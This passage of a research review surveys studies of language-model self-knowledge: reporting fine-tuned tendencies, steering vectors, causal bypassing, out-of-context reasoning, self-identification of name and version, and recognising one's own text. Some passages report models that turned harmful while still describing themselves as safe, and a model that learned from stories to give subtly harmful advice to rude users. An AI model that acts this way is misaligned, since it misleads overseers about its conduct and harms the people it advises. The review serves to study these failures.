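Wang and colleagues studied what fine-tuning on risky choices changes inside a model. They used adapters, which are small sets of added weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. An adapter on one layer of Gemma 3 12B worked as well as adapters on every layer. They recorded what this adapter added to the model's activity at 40 points, 20 in a training example and 20 in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions pointed along almost the same line every time.

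The adapter was thus doing roughly the same thing to every text, so the researchers replaced it with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. Training the vector to make the model choose risky or safe options also made the model describe itself accordingly. The researchers could partly interpret the vectors. They extracted one from an adapter trained on safe choices and compared it with the model's vocabulary. The closest words included "lowering" and "cautious", but also "clarinet".

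Wang and colleagues propose that the original model already represents the concept of risk and uses it in many tasks, and that fine-tuning amplifies this representation. The vector makes the model more likely to choose the gamble when offered lotteries and to answer "risky" when asked about its character.

Bozoukov and colleagues extended this finding to insecure code and the secret-word game. They used rank-1 adapters, the smallest kind. If a layer normally turns its input x into Wx, a rank-1 adapter changes the output to

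Wx + α(a · x)b

where a and b are two learned vectors and α is a fixed scale. The adapter can only add more or less of b. Models with one such adapter described their behavior in 100% of answers about risk and 85% of answers about code, as good as with a much larger adapter. In the game they did somewhat worse, at 66% for "ring" and 56% for "spring". A single trained vector gave similar results in all four cases.

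The vectors were specific to the behavior. In a Qwen model, the vectors for risky choices and insecure code were nearly unrelated, and the one for risky choices produced self-reports of insecure code in only about 20% of answers. Fine-tuning therefore did not simply make the model more willing to admit faults. The results also suggest that fine-tuning does not switch on a general ability in models to observe themselves. Bozoukov and colleagues suspect that the models adopt separate "self-aware personas" for different situations.

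Adding a vector that represents risk could also make a model describe other assistants as risk-seeking. Researchers could check this easily by adding the vector and asking the model the same question about another assistant. If those answers changed as much as the model's answers about itself, the vector's effect would not be specific to how the model describes itself.

### Whether the report depends on the behavior

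*Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes a general weakness of these experiments. Training a model to take risks might also store the fact "I am risk-seeking" in its weights. The model's self-report would then be true but would not depend on its preferences, so if the model stopped taking risks, it would still call itself risk-seeking. Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing, and it matters because stored facts are likely to be wrong in situations that training did not cover.

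Betley and colleagues had already acknowledged that the behavior and the description might be two separate effects of the same training data. Plunkett and colleagues say the same of their own study, which did not test whether the models were introspecting. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, however, Lindsey argues that Betley and colleagues' models must have used privileged access to their own internals. Lindsey also argues that the vector Wang and colleagues found points to a mechanism partly like the one that lets models notice injected concepts.

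The vector is consistent with both views. Since one small addition produces both the behavior and the report, the report is less likely to come from a separately stored sentence. But whether the report depends on the tendency is partly a question of how the tendency is defined. If the tendency is the heightened concept of risk, the report depends on it. If it is the process by which the model chooses lotteries, the vector affects the choice and the report separately, and the model doesn't need one to produce the other. Researchers could distinguish these cases by blocking the vector's effect on the model's choices and checking whether the model still calls itself risk-seeking.

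The studies of harmful models show that a model's description of itself can differ from its behavior. Weckauff and colleagues found that the directions in a model's activity for harmful behavior and for rating itself as misaligned were nearly at right angles in all six copies. This analysis is preliminary, and directions from different tasks might differ for other reasons, but it agrees with what the models did. Three copies became harmful while still choosing the safe description, and in the GPT-4.1 models retrained on correct trivia answers, self-ratings fell more than harmfulness did.

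Atkinson and colleagues found better evidence that a report can share a cause with the behavior. They took the checkpoints from steps 1,000 and 3,000, which both chose well but differed in how accurately they reported. They trained small adapters for new characters on top of each checkpoint, producing 32 matched pairs, and estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical (95% interval for the difference: 0.16 to 0.36).

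They checked this by switching on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. Where the information is stored also seems to matter. A Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters could not report its weights after normal training, but its reports improved markedly when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. They suspect the preferences must be stored early enough for later layers to put them into words.

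This is the best evidence so far that planted preferences can themselves shape a model's reports. However, all the accurate reporters were built on the later checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier one, so the 32 pairs largely repeat one comparison between two checkpoints. Anything else that changed between steps 1,000 and 3,000 could contribute to the difference. The scores also overlap too much to classify a single model reliably.

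Causal bypassing is also a practical problem. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report internal quantities such as the activity of a single artificial neuron. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports were accurate on normal text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value while the model was running, the reports often did not reflect the change, especially for neurons in late layers, because the models had learned to infer the usual value from other cues. Reports matched the replaced values much better when training included such replacements.

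Tang and colleagues could do this because they knew exactly which number to replace, but nobody knows how to replace a tendency to ask clarifying questions without affecting anything else. Even a report that passed such a test would not establish introspection in the strong sense used by Singh and colleagues. They accept that the simulation proposed by Binder and colleagues would give a model privileged access, but deny that it is introspection in this sense, because the model need not represent anything about its own representations.

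### Planted and natural tendencies

A model that can report a tendency it was trained to have may still be poor at reporting its ordinary ones. Betley and colleagues trained their models on examples that consistently favored one behavior with a common name. Most natural tendencies are weaker and depend more on the situation. A small change that makes a model "risky" can use an existing concept of risk, but the model may have no existing concept for quietly dropping a condition when a hotel request is impossible to meet.

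The GPT-4.1 results fit this concern, since the model's self-ratings tracked the large changes in its harmfulness but did not reflect much of the harmfulness that remained after it was retrained on correct trivia answers. In ordinary models, Blandfort and Pawar found almost no correlation between direct self-reports and behavior.

Plunkett and colleagues also tested natural preferences, by having their models choose for 100 characters that had not appeared in training. Before any training in self-report, the correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for the smaller model, only slightly lower than for planted weights. But common sense could produce this result, because a model that predicts that people like spacious apartments will both choose them and report that it values space. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that common sense also explains why most of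 their models gave better-than-chance reports before any fine-tuning.

Training on planted weights raised these correlations to 0.71 and 0.70. This suggests that practice with known answers can improve reports about preferences that nobody planted, although part of the gain may come from learning how to use the scale. These natural preferences still concerned fictional characters choosing between products. Blandfort and Pawar found that training can also change the behavior a model is learning to describe, so researchers have to measure the behavior again afterwards.

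Researchers could also use planted tendencies to test whether a model can pick out its own description from several. They could train copies of one model to have different habits at realistic strengths, so that one copy asks clarifying questions in 20% of tasks and another in 60%. They could then write a third-person description of each copy and ask every copy to find its own. Because the copies would share a name and a public reputation, they couldn't use either to identify the right description. Researchers should also train each copy on records of the other copies' behavior and ask it to match the other descriptions to those copies. If a copy identified its own description more accurately than the other copies did, its advantage would have to come from what fine-tuning had done to it.

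## Models that learn about an assistant from text written about it

A model could also learn about its own behavior from text that describes it. Its training data may include a review complaining that an assistant never asks clarifying questions, but the review helps only if the model recognizes that it is the assistant described. *Self-Awareness*, a proposal for tests of such abilities, calls this step self-location. A model that can't self-locate may correctly answer questions about what the named assistant should do, yet act as if the name were not its own.

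Models can behave as a written description of an assistant says when the prompt includes the assistant's name. They are much worse at naming the assistant from its behavior, and many deployed models can't give their own exact name unless someone supplies it.

### From a description to a behavior

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of out-of-context reasoning and tested it using seven fictional chatbots. They fine-tuned a base model, which has had no training as an assistant, on 300 paraphrases of each chatbot's description. One chatbot, Pangolin, answers every question in German. When later prompted to reply as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the prompt didn't mention the language. It failed as Aardvark, which responds to the name of a country with that country's international calling code. Larger models did better than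 smaller ones.

In a harder version, the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot, so the model had to connect the company with the chatbot and the chatbot with its behavior.

Information about a real assistant is usually scattered over many documents. Wang and colleagues describe a follow-up study by Treutlein and colleagues in which models could identify something from many training examples even when no single example contained enough information to do so.

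These experiments show that a model can act on a description it has read, but the prompt told the model which chatbot to be. It could have played any of the seven. In a lineup, the model instead has to identify the assistant from its behavior.

### From a behavior back to a name

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested this direction. Abduction means inferring the most likely explanation for what one observes, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. The experiment had three steps:

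1. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on questions and answers about three fictional chatbots. They checked by hand that the data described the chatbots without showing any examples of how they talk.
2. They began a conversation with some replies typical of one chatbot, placed where the model's own replies would normally be.
3. They asked the model for its name and a description of its behavior, in 100 conversations for each number of examples.

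An inference counted as successful if the model gave the right name more often than the other names, and more often than it did with no examples. GPT-4o met both conditions for one chatbot.

| Chatbot | Example replies | Did GPT-4o infer the name? |
|---|---|---|
| Pangolin | In German | Yes. It gave the name 49% of the time with no examples and at least 84% with one or more |
| Albatross | Only "yes" or "no", and always wrong | No |
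| Axolotl | At least 90% of words begin with a vowel | No. It gave the name less often than with no examples |

GPT-4o mini failed on all three. As a control, Imran and colleagues gave the same conversations to both models without fine-tuning. Neither identified itself as any of the chatbots, so the names in the successful case must have come from the descriptions.

The 49% is surprising because nothing in the training data identified GPT-4o as Pangolin; a typical answer only recommended Pangolin to users who wanted German. Training on text about three chatbots apparently made the model claim to be one of them about half the time, before training included any evidence that it was. A developer who trains a model on descriptions of several assistants could cause similar false claims.

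The German replies raised the odds of the answer "Pangolin" from about even to at least 5 to 1. The next most common name, Axolotl, came up less than 1% of the time.

It is unclear why the other two chatbots were harder. GPT-4o may need fewer tokens, the units in which it writes text, to produce the name Pangolin. But Imran and colleagues point out that this wouldn't explain why GPT-4o also described Pangolin's behavior more often than the others'. A simpler possibility is that a reader can spot German after a few words, but has to check the facts to see that Albatross is always wrong and may not notice Axolotl's vowels at all. Most tendencies that distinguish real assistants are at least as hard to spot as the vowels.

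GPT-4o's success with Pangolin also doesn't require self-knowledge. Another model had written the German replies, and Imran and colleagues treat the question about the model's name as equivalent to asking which chatbot wrote them. Any reader who had studied the descriptions could have answered it. To test whether GPT-4o was reasoning about itself, researchers could attribute the same replies to a different assistant and ask for that assistant's name.

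GPT-4o may not have reasoned in steps either. It could have identified the replies as German and then retrieved the name of the chatbot that answers in German. Fine-tuning may instead have linked the name so closely with German that any German text led the model to produce it. Imran and colleagues note that only step-by-step reasoning would let a model determine which chatbot did not write the replies, or whether it was named after an amphibian.

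### When the description makes a behavior easier to learn

In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained the models to behave like Axolotl over seven rounds of 50 replies each. In the first round, 30% to 40% of the words in each reply began with a vowel, and by the last round more than 90% did.

The GPT-4o that had read the descriptions used vowels for half of its words after four rounds, while the ordinary GPT-4o took all seven. The descriptions did not significantly help GPT-4o mini.

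After each round, they also asked the model that had read the descriptions who it was, this time without any examples in the conversation. In the first five rounds, it called itself Axolotl more often than before the training, most often after the second. From the sixth round on, it did so less often than before the training, though its replies were by then much more like Axolotl's. It may have forgotten the descriptions as it learned from new data.

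### Traits from stories about people

Text that doesn't mention an AI can still shape the Assistant. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on thousands of short third-person stories about human characters. When tested in ordinary conversations unrelated to stories, the Assistant showed some of the characters' traits, though it still called itself an AI.

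GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories. In 100 of them, a character gives good advice until someone insults them, then gives subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. A copy trained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9% of conversations with a rude user.

Other stories showed a trait only through body language. A helper's fingers might pause over the keyboard when someone mentioned a spreadsheet, but the helper never complained and always gave good advice. Researchers then had Kimi choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task. It chose the spreadsheet 16% of the time after stories in which helpers seemed to dislike spreadsheets, 43% after neutral stories, and 66% after stories in which helpers seemed to like them. The preference also spread to tasks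 the stories didn't cover, such as logic puzzles, so Kimi had learned something more general than a reaction to the word "spreadsheet".

To find out which characters had the most influence, the researchers mixed stories about two types of character. Each type had a different odd habit, but both habits had the same trigger. When someone told them not to do something, for example, one type started talking about bees and the other about crows. The researchers also trained on a second set with the habits swapped, so that the result didn't depend on which habit was easier to learn. For the comparison of universities, they used similar habits and a different trigger.

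| Characters in the stories | Assistant showed the first type's habit | Assistant showed the second type's habit |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful or dismissive | about 50% | about 10% |
| Giving help or seeking it | about 30% | about 20% |
| From an elite or a non-elite university | 49.6% | 21.7% |

Helpful characters also had more influence than sarcastic ones, saboteurs, and peers who both asked and answered questions. But Kimi learned the other characters' habits too, and the persona it was playing largely determined which habit it showed. When a system prompt made Kimi dismissive, it showed the dismissive characters' habit more often than the helpful characters' habit.

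The result for universities is the strangest, because the stories differed only in the university named on a cup, a sweatshirt or a diploma, and developers don't train the Assistant to think it attended an elite one. The effect extended to moral views. When characters from elite universities argued for protecting future generations and the others argued for helping people alive today, GPT-4.1 favored future generations in 54.8% of its free-form answers, compared with 21.1% when the roles were reversed. The model may just give more weight to prestigious sources. The researchers doubt this because earlier work found that a source's credibility had little effect on models' beliefs, but that work used a different kind of training data.

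A character can affect the Assistant without the model judging that the two are alike, so this influence is not self-recognition. In preliminary experiments, stories about AIs had no significantly greater effect than stories about people, which is a reason to doubt that models automatically apply texts about AI assistants to themselves.

The results also complicate any test that uses published descriptions, because a description may fit a model because the model was trained on it, rather than because someone observed that model and wrote down what it did. For example, a new model trained on thousands of comments about its predecessor's apologies might apologize more. This is speculative, since the stories made up most or all of the fine-tuning data in these experiments, whereas comments about any one assistant are a tiny part of a real training set. When the researchers mixed the stories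 with text like that used in pretraining, a base model picked up the habits much less strongly.

### Knowing one's family

A model that can identify itself by name could use that name to find facts about itself in its training text. Most models correctly give the name of their model family most of the time. *who do llms self identify as* tested 190 models with eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", in eight languages, five times each and with no system prompt. About 60% of the models gave another family's name at least once.

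That sounds worse than it is, because each model had 320 chances to get it wrong. If a model errs in just 0.3% of its answers and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one error is

1 − 0.997³²⁰ ≈ 0.62

The median model got less than 1% of its answers wrong. Across all models, about 8% of answers were wrong, so a minority of models made most of the mistakes.

When Kimi K2 and K2.5 get their own name wrong, the answer is nearly always Claude. Other models seem to have no stable identity. Perceptron Mk1, for example, was wrong 88% of the time and gave more than a dozen different names. Claude Opus 4.8 got its name wrong only in Chinese.

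Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, is a common explanation for the consistent errors. Models may also learn a name from the large amount of web text about ChatGPT and Claude. They favor the same two families when they guess who wrote an anonymous text.

Leading questions also produce errors. When the researcher asked models "Are you X?" about ten model families, they most readily agreed to being Qwen, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Almost none said yes to Llama or Mistral. Changing the names of the candidates in a lineup could therefore change the results, even if the descriptions stay the same.

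### Not knowing one's version

In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models, without a system prompt, which model they thought they were. The models could make several guesses, with a probability for each. They identified with their family but did not know their tier, such as Haiku or Opus, or their version, such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5. In ordinary chat products, the system prompt usually contains this information.

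The models also misjudged their abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 estimated similar scores for themselves on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, although Fable is Anthropic's strongest public model and Haiku is its smallest tier. Variengien then gave models web access and let them write code to test themselves, but the models barely changed their estimates. Most of the small change came from models working out when their training data ended and assuming they were released after that date.

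Variengien suggests that models base their picture of themselves more on text about earlier models than on their own behavior. They solve huge numbers of very hard problems in training, yet seem to remember nothing about it. This suggestion fits the finding that recent models underestimate themselves, because the strongest models they have read about are older and weaker.

These results come from quick experiments, and the capability estimates have another possible explanation. A model may have a fair idea of what it can do but not know what index score that corresponds to, especially if its training data contain only older scores. That wouldn't explain why the models don't know which version they are.

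A model's knowledge cutoff is a weak clue to its version. Shankar (2026), in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs*, estimated cutoffs by quizzing models on what happened on particular days. For all Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards, knowledge of events seemed to end around the end of December 2025, which Shankar takes as a sign that they share one pretraining run. The three GPT-5.6 models also appear to share one. These are an outsider's estimates, and Anthropic gives a later date for Opus 5. But if they are roughly right, even a model that could identify its exact cutoff could only narrow its identity down to a group of models.

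Testers can't always be sure that a model has no system prompt. Willison (2025) noticed that GPT-5 seemed to have a hidden one even when developers used it directly. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports an earlier survey of 102 models, which left out 25 others because every available provider added hidden instructions. Hidden text is a bigger problem when a model gets its name right, since the text may have contained the answer. If a model can't state its version, any hidden prompt evidently didn't help it much.

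### Why the version matters

Suppose a website accurately describes how Claude Opus 5.5 behaves. For a model to recognize itself in that description from memory, it has to know both that Opus 5.5 behaves this way and that it is Opus 5.5. If the model thinks there is a 30% chance that it is Opus 5.5, it should be no more than 30% confident that the description is about itself, unless it has other evidence about its own behavior. A model that is more confident than that is overconfident, even if it is right.

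A system prompt can identify a model as Opus 5.5, but the model may still recall only what people wrote about earlier versions. Willison describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, avoids this problem by fetching its current documentation when a user asks how it works.

Whether a model can pick out its own description from its family name alone depends on the lineup. If all four descriptions are of Claude models, which behave quite differently from one another, knowing that it is Claude doesn't help. If the descriptions come from four different companies, the family name could be enough for a perfect score, provided the model has read how each company's assistant behaves. Testers should therefore include both kinds of lineup and report the results separately.

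### A name without the habits

A model that knows its exact version may still not know how it behaves. The models Blandfort and Pawar tested predicted exam results from a description alone no better for their own name than for other names. A model may have learned nothing about its own name, or only general statements about AI assistants.

A model can also know its habits without knowing its name. The fine-tuned models in the previous section could often describe a planted tendency, although no name distinguished them from the original model. In the experiment by Imran and colleagues, the models were better at describing the behavior in the examples than at naming the chatbot. A lineup without names tests this knowledge of behavior, so a model could in principle get a perfect score while believing that it is ChatGPT.

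A model that calls itself by the wrong name could be worse at recognizing descriptions of its own behavior than a model with no name for itself. Kimi K2.5, which sometimes introduces itself as Claude, might choose a description because it matches what people have written about Claude. Distillation could have given Kimi some of Claude's habits along with the name, though Song and colleagues' small Gemma model did not pick up those habits from Claude's work. The correct answer for Kimi is the description that fits its measured behavior, whatever it calls itself.

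## Whether models recognize their own outputs

Kimi K2.5 sometimes calls itself Claude, but it might still be able to tell a paragraph it wrote from one Claude wrote. Researchers have tested whether models recognize their own text much more often than whether they recognize descriptions of their behavior, and their conclusions conflict. Models can often tell their own text from human text. They are much worse at telling it from other models' text, and when they seem to succeed, they may be relying on the text's length or quality.

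### The first tests

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models that grade text favor their own work because they recognize it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarize 1,000 BBC articles in one sentence each, and 1,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail in three or four short lines each. They then showed each model an article with two summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person, and asked which it had written.

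They give GPT-4's overall accuracy as 73.5%, while the other two models did little better than chance. They asked every question twice, with the summaries in both orders, and many answers changed with the order:

| Model and articles | Right both times | Wrong both times | Changed its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, BBC | 53.8% | 15.1% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4, CNN and Daily Mail | 59.5% | 2.2% | 38.3% |
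| GPT-3.5, BBC | 26.9% | 14.9% | 58.2% |
| GPT-3.5, CNN and Daily Mail | 14.9% | 23.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, BBC | 8.7% | 8.1% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, CNN and Daily Mail | 0% | 0% | 100% |

GPT-4 had to pick which of two summaries of a CNN or Daily Mail article it had written. When its answer was consistent, it was right 96% of the time. When asked only which summary it preferred, it consistently chose its own for 88% of these pairs. It could therefore have done well on the recognition task by picking the summary it preferred.

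A model might also identify its own summaries by their length. As a control, Panickssery and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-3.5 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles to pick the longer of two summaries. When they then asked it which summary it had written, it scored only 0.17, where chance is 0.5. It had apparently kept picking the longer one, so a model that always picked the shorter one would have scored about 0.83 without using any information about style.

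They also fine-tuned models to recognize their own summaries, using 500 articles, and reported accuracy above 90% for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Their detailed scores, which measure a model's average confidence in the right answer, support this only for GPT-3.5. It scored 0.90 on new BBC articles, 0.96 on new CNN and Daily Mail articles, and about 0.75 when they trained it on one source and tested it on the other. Llama 2's scores stayed below 0.80. Llama 2's scores are also hard to interpret, because a copy trained to answer "1" every time scored 0.95 in one test.

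The gains for GPT-3.5 show that the summaries contain enough clues to identify their author. Classifiers can learn such clues too, so the gains aren't evidence that GPT-3.5 had information about its own style before the training.

Davidson and colleagues asked ten models to pick out their own answers to questions meant to reveal their identity, and found that the models mostly picked the best answer. Each model made more than 45,000 choices, and the researchers discarded answers that named a model or a company. On some questions, a model found its own answer more than 90% of the time, but no more than five of the ten models exceeded 70% accuracy on any one question. Models did no better on questions they had written themselves.

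The high scores often came from answers with a recognizable opening. Llama 3 70B tended to compliment the user, and Claude 3 Opus often said that an AI can't do such a task before doing it anyway. With answers limited to 100 words, Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer 82% of the time when the answer began with an introductory remark, and 62% when it contained neither a remark nor a refusal. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 80% and 67%. Both models favored their own answers even without these clues, though this may have been because the answers were good. Opening remarks are also a habit of the model, so a model that uses them as a clue may be recognizing itself in a modest sense.

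A third test from 2024 comes from the Situational Awareness Dataset, Laine and colleagues' collection of questions about a model's own nature and circumstances. A model continues the beginning of a human-written text, from a source such as Reddit or the EU's AI Act, and later has to tell its continuation from the original. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes the results as mixed, with some models clearly above chance.

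### What Llama 3 relied on

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, investigated what a model relies on when it recognizes its own text. (Nina Panickssery is not the Panickssery who worked on the summary study.) They gave Llama 3 8B pairs of texts from four datasets: the two sets of news summaries, tasks about Wikipedia articles, and continuations from the Situational Awareness Dataset. Llama could tell its own text from human text in all four, and from other models' text in all but the continuations.

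The researchers then noticed that Llama was using length to recognize its own texts, which were longer than the human ones in three of the four sets and often longer than those of other models. After they trimmed all the texts to the same number of characters, Llama lost all or most of its ability to tell its texts from those of other models, except the base version of Llama 3, whose text can be garbled. It could still tell its texts from human ones, though mostly less well. On the Wikipedia tasks it improved, because the human answers there had been longer and relying on length had caused errors.

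Length may be a fair clue. The assistant version correctly took the longer news summaries to be its own, whereas the base version, which also used length, took them to be someone else's. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the assistant version had learned what kind of output it produces. If so, trimming the texts removed part of what the test was meant to measure.

They also showed each model one text at a time and asked whether it had written the text. For pairs of trimmed texts, the table shows how often the model gave "yes" a higher probability after its own text than after the human one.

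| Texts | Assistant version | Base version |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| BBC summaries | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Wikipedia tasks | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The assistant version did better than chance on everything except the Wikipedia tasks. It didn't seem to rely on how predictable it found a text, although *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) finds that models become more certain of what comes next when they read their own text.

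Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that Llama had learned its own style during the training that made it an assistant. But it might only have learned how AI assistants write, which would let it tell its text from a person's without recognizing the text as its own. They point out that similar training probably makes assistants' writing easy to tell from people's but hard to tell from other assistants', and they found this pattern.

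### A direction that makes Llama claim a text

The researchers next looked for the part of Llama's internal activity involved in these judgments. They took 290 pairs of texts, one by Llama and one by a person, for which Llama had correctly identified both authors. They subtracted Llama's average activity for the human texts from its average activity for its own texts, which gave them a direction in that activity. They then removed the parts of this direction connected with merely producing answers such as "A", "yes" or "I". They could add the resulting direction to Llama's activity or remove it, as with the steering vectors in the fine-tuning experiments.

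Adding enough of this direction in the middle layers made Llama claim to have written every text, and subtracting it made Llama deny writing any of them. When asked who had written a news report about election lawsuits, Llama normally guessed a journalist, but with the direction added it answered, "I think that I wrote this!" Adding the direction at the most effective layer didn't affect an unrelated yes-or-no task about people's names, so it doesn't just make Llama agreeable, though subtracting it had a modest effect on that task.

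Llama also seems to use this direction without any intervention. When the researchers removed it at the point where Llama answers, Llama claimed to have written fewer than 30% of texts instead of about 50%. In another experiment, they changed the direction only while Llama was reading the text. Llama then claimed the text if they had added the direction and disowned it if they had subtracted it. They could also switch Llama's choice between two texts this way.

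The direction controls whether Llama claims a text but has little to do with whether Llama is right. Removing it when Llama answered reduced claims whether or not Llama had written the text. Removing it while Llama was reading made Llama less confident in the correct answer in only 53% to 58% of cases, where 50% would mean no effect. The texts that activated the direction most were cheerful and conversational, and those at the other extreme were unpleasant or technically complex, so the direction seems to measure how much a text sounds like an AI assistant. The researchers built it only from comparisons with human text, so it may well respond to a cheerful reply by ChatGPT too.

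### Ten models and ten names

In October 2025, Bai and colleagues reported testing ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, in response to prompts for stories, explanations and opinion essays. Every model then judged all the texts.

When the models had to choose the author from a list of all ten, they were right between 10% and 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Only five models named themselves as the author of any short text, and only four named themselves for any long text. The models chose a GPT or Claude model 94.0% of the time for short texts and 97.7% of the time for long texts, although GPT and Claude models had written just 40% of the texts.

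Asking models the yes-or-no question "Did you write this?" gave no better evidence of recognition. Average accuracy was 82.1% for short texts and 72.3% for long ones, compared with 90% for a model that always says no. Longer texts contain more clues to style, so a model that recognized its own style should have been more accurate on them. Instead, Gemini claimed most of the long texts, which it had not done with the short ones. Bai and colleagues also computed an F1 score, which combines the share of a model's claims that are correct with the share of its own texts that it claims. Every model scored below 30%, and a model that claimed every text would score 18%.

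Four of the models gave reasons for their answers. They often described GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini as top-tier models, and attributed well-written texts to them. GPT-5 was reluctant to identify texts as its own because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". It also attributed one text to Claude on the grounds that Claude often uses the phrase "not merely". Gemini had written that text, and used the phrase more than any other model in the study.

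When asked "Who are you?", nine of the ten models gave the right family every time, while GLM called itself Claude in half of its answers. Confusion about their own identity therefore doesn't explain most of the models' failures. But the ten-way choice used exact product names, and GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as fake on the grounds that the model had not come out yet. A model that reasons this way would never choose its own name, even if it recognized its style. In a small preliminary experiment, asking for families instead of exact names didn't seem to help. Bai and colleagues also suggest that companies may have deliberately trained their models not to claim authorship, which would make recognition hard to detect by asking.

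### Recognition that doesn't reach the answer

Two months earlier, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, had argued that models can recognize their own texts internally but that their answers don't reflect this. They showed three models with about 8 billion parameters each (Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3) one text at a time. The models' average accuracy was 39% to 49%, yet each model's internal activity differed between its own texts and those of others.

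Zhou and colleagues used this difference to correct the answers:

1. They recorded a model's final-layer activity as it read examples of its own texts and of texts from one other source.
2. They found the main patterns of activity for each group.
3. For a new text, they measured which group's patterns the activity matched better, and assigned the text to that group.
4. They then altered the model's activity so that it gave the corresponding answer.

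Average accuracy rose to 83.25% for Qwen, 66.19% for Llama and 88.01% for DeepSeek. Accuracy depended heavily on whose texts the model had to distinguish from its own. Qwen's accuracy was 99.5% when the other texts were written by humans, 94.25% when they were ChatGPT's, 73.5% when they were DeepSeek's and 65.7% when they were Llama's.

The researchers describe this as awakening an awareness that the models already had, but the method itself identifies who wrote the text, using examples with known authors, and then makes the model output that answer. Any language model's activity will differ between texts in different styles, so being able to separate the texts by the model's activity doesn't show that the model represents some of them as its own. Researchers could test this by applying the same method to another model's activity. If Llama's activity separated Qwen's texts from ChatGPT's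 just as well, Qwen's result would only show that the texts differ.

### The task in AwarenessBench

The most recent of these tests is in *AwarenessBench*, which adapts the continuation task from the Situational Awareness Dataset for 18 models. In half of the task, the model sees a labeled pair of texts and has to say whether it is ENTITY 1 or ENTITY 2. In the other half, it also sees a new pair and has to match each text to the right entity. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

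Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to score above 50 on all 15 benchmark tasks, including the recognition task. On most of the tasks, the average model got between 22% and 46% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. If this holds for the recognition task, average accuracy on it was about 61% to 73%. Three people who tried the task in a pilot all scored 100%.

An above-chance score here is weak evidence of self-recognition. Half the test asks the model to match new texts to ENTITY 1 or ENTITY 2, which any good reader can do by noticing similar styles. The other half asks the model which entity it is, but this only requires it to tell AI text from human text and to know that it is an AI. A hypothetical model that scored 90% on the first half and guessed on the second would average 70%.

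### Why the results disagree

The choice of comparison text probably explains most of the disagreement. Panickssery and colleagues found that human summaries were the easiest for all three models to rule out. Ackerman and Panickssery found that, after they matched the texts for length, models could do little more than distinguish their own text from human text. Bai and colleagues used no human texts and found almost no self-recognition. These results are compatible if models can roughly recognize the writing style of AI assistants but can't distinguish their own writing from that of other assistants.

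Differences in text quality can make the same ability to recognize one's own writing look strong or weak. A habit of picking the best text could explain both GPT-4's success against weaker models and the tendency to choose GPT and Claude in the ten-way test. Davidson and colleagues found further support for this explanation when they hid the questions and paired answers to different questions, which makes quality harder to compare. Many models' choices then moved toward 50%. However, this change also makes styles harder to compare, so the result doesn't settle whether the models had been using quality or style.

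Models can recognize their own writing more easily when shown two texts than when shown one, because they only have to decide which is more like their own. With a single text, a model also needs a threshold for answering yes, and this threshold varies widely between models. When Panickssery and colleagues tested models on single summaries, GPT-4 very rarely labeled any summary as its own, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to label summaries as their own.

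Researchers also measure recognition differently. GPT-4 rarely said it had written a summary, but it gave "yes" a higher probability when the summary was its own. Panickssery and colleagues counted this as a sign of recognition, and Ackerman and Panickssery used a similar measure. Bai and colleagues recorded only the final answers, so their test would not have distinguished a model like GPT-4 from one that recognized nothing. Some of the recent models that nearly always answered "no" may have had the same ability without it showing in their answers.

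The effect of prompt wording is less clear. Panickssery and colleagues saw little effect in preliminary experiments, and Bai and colleagues found that listing the possible authors before the yes-or-no question hardly helped. But GPT-5 expressed concern about claiming authorship without certainty, which suggests that asking "which text is more likely yours?" might produce different results from asking "did you write this?"

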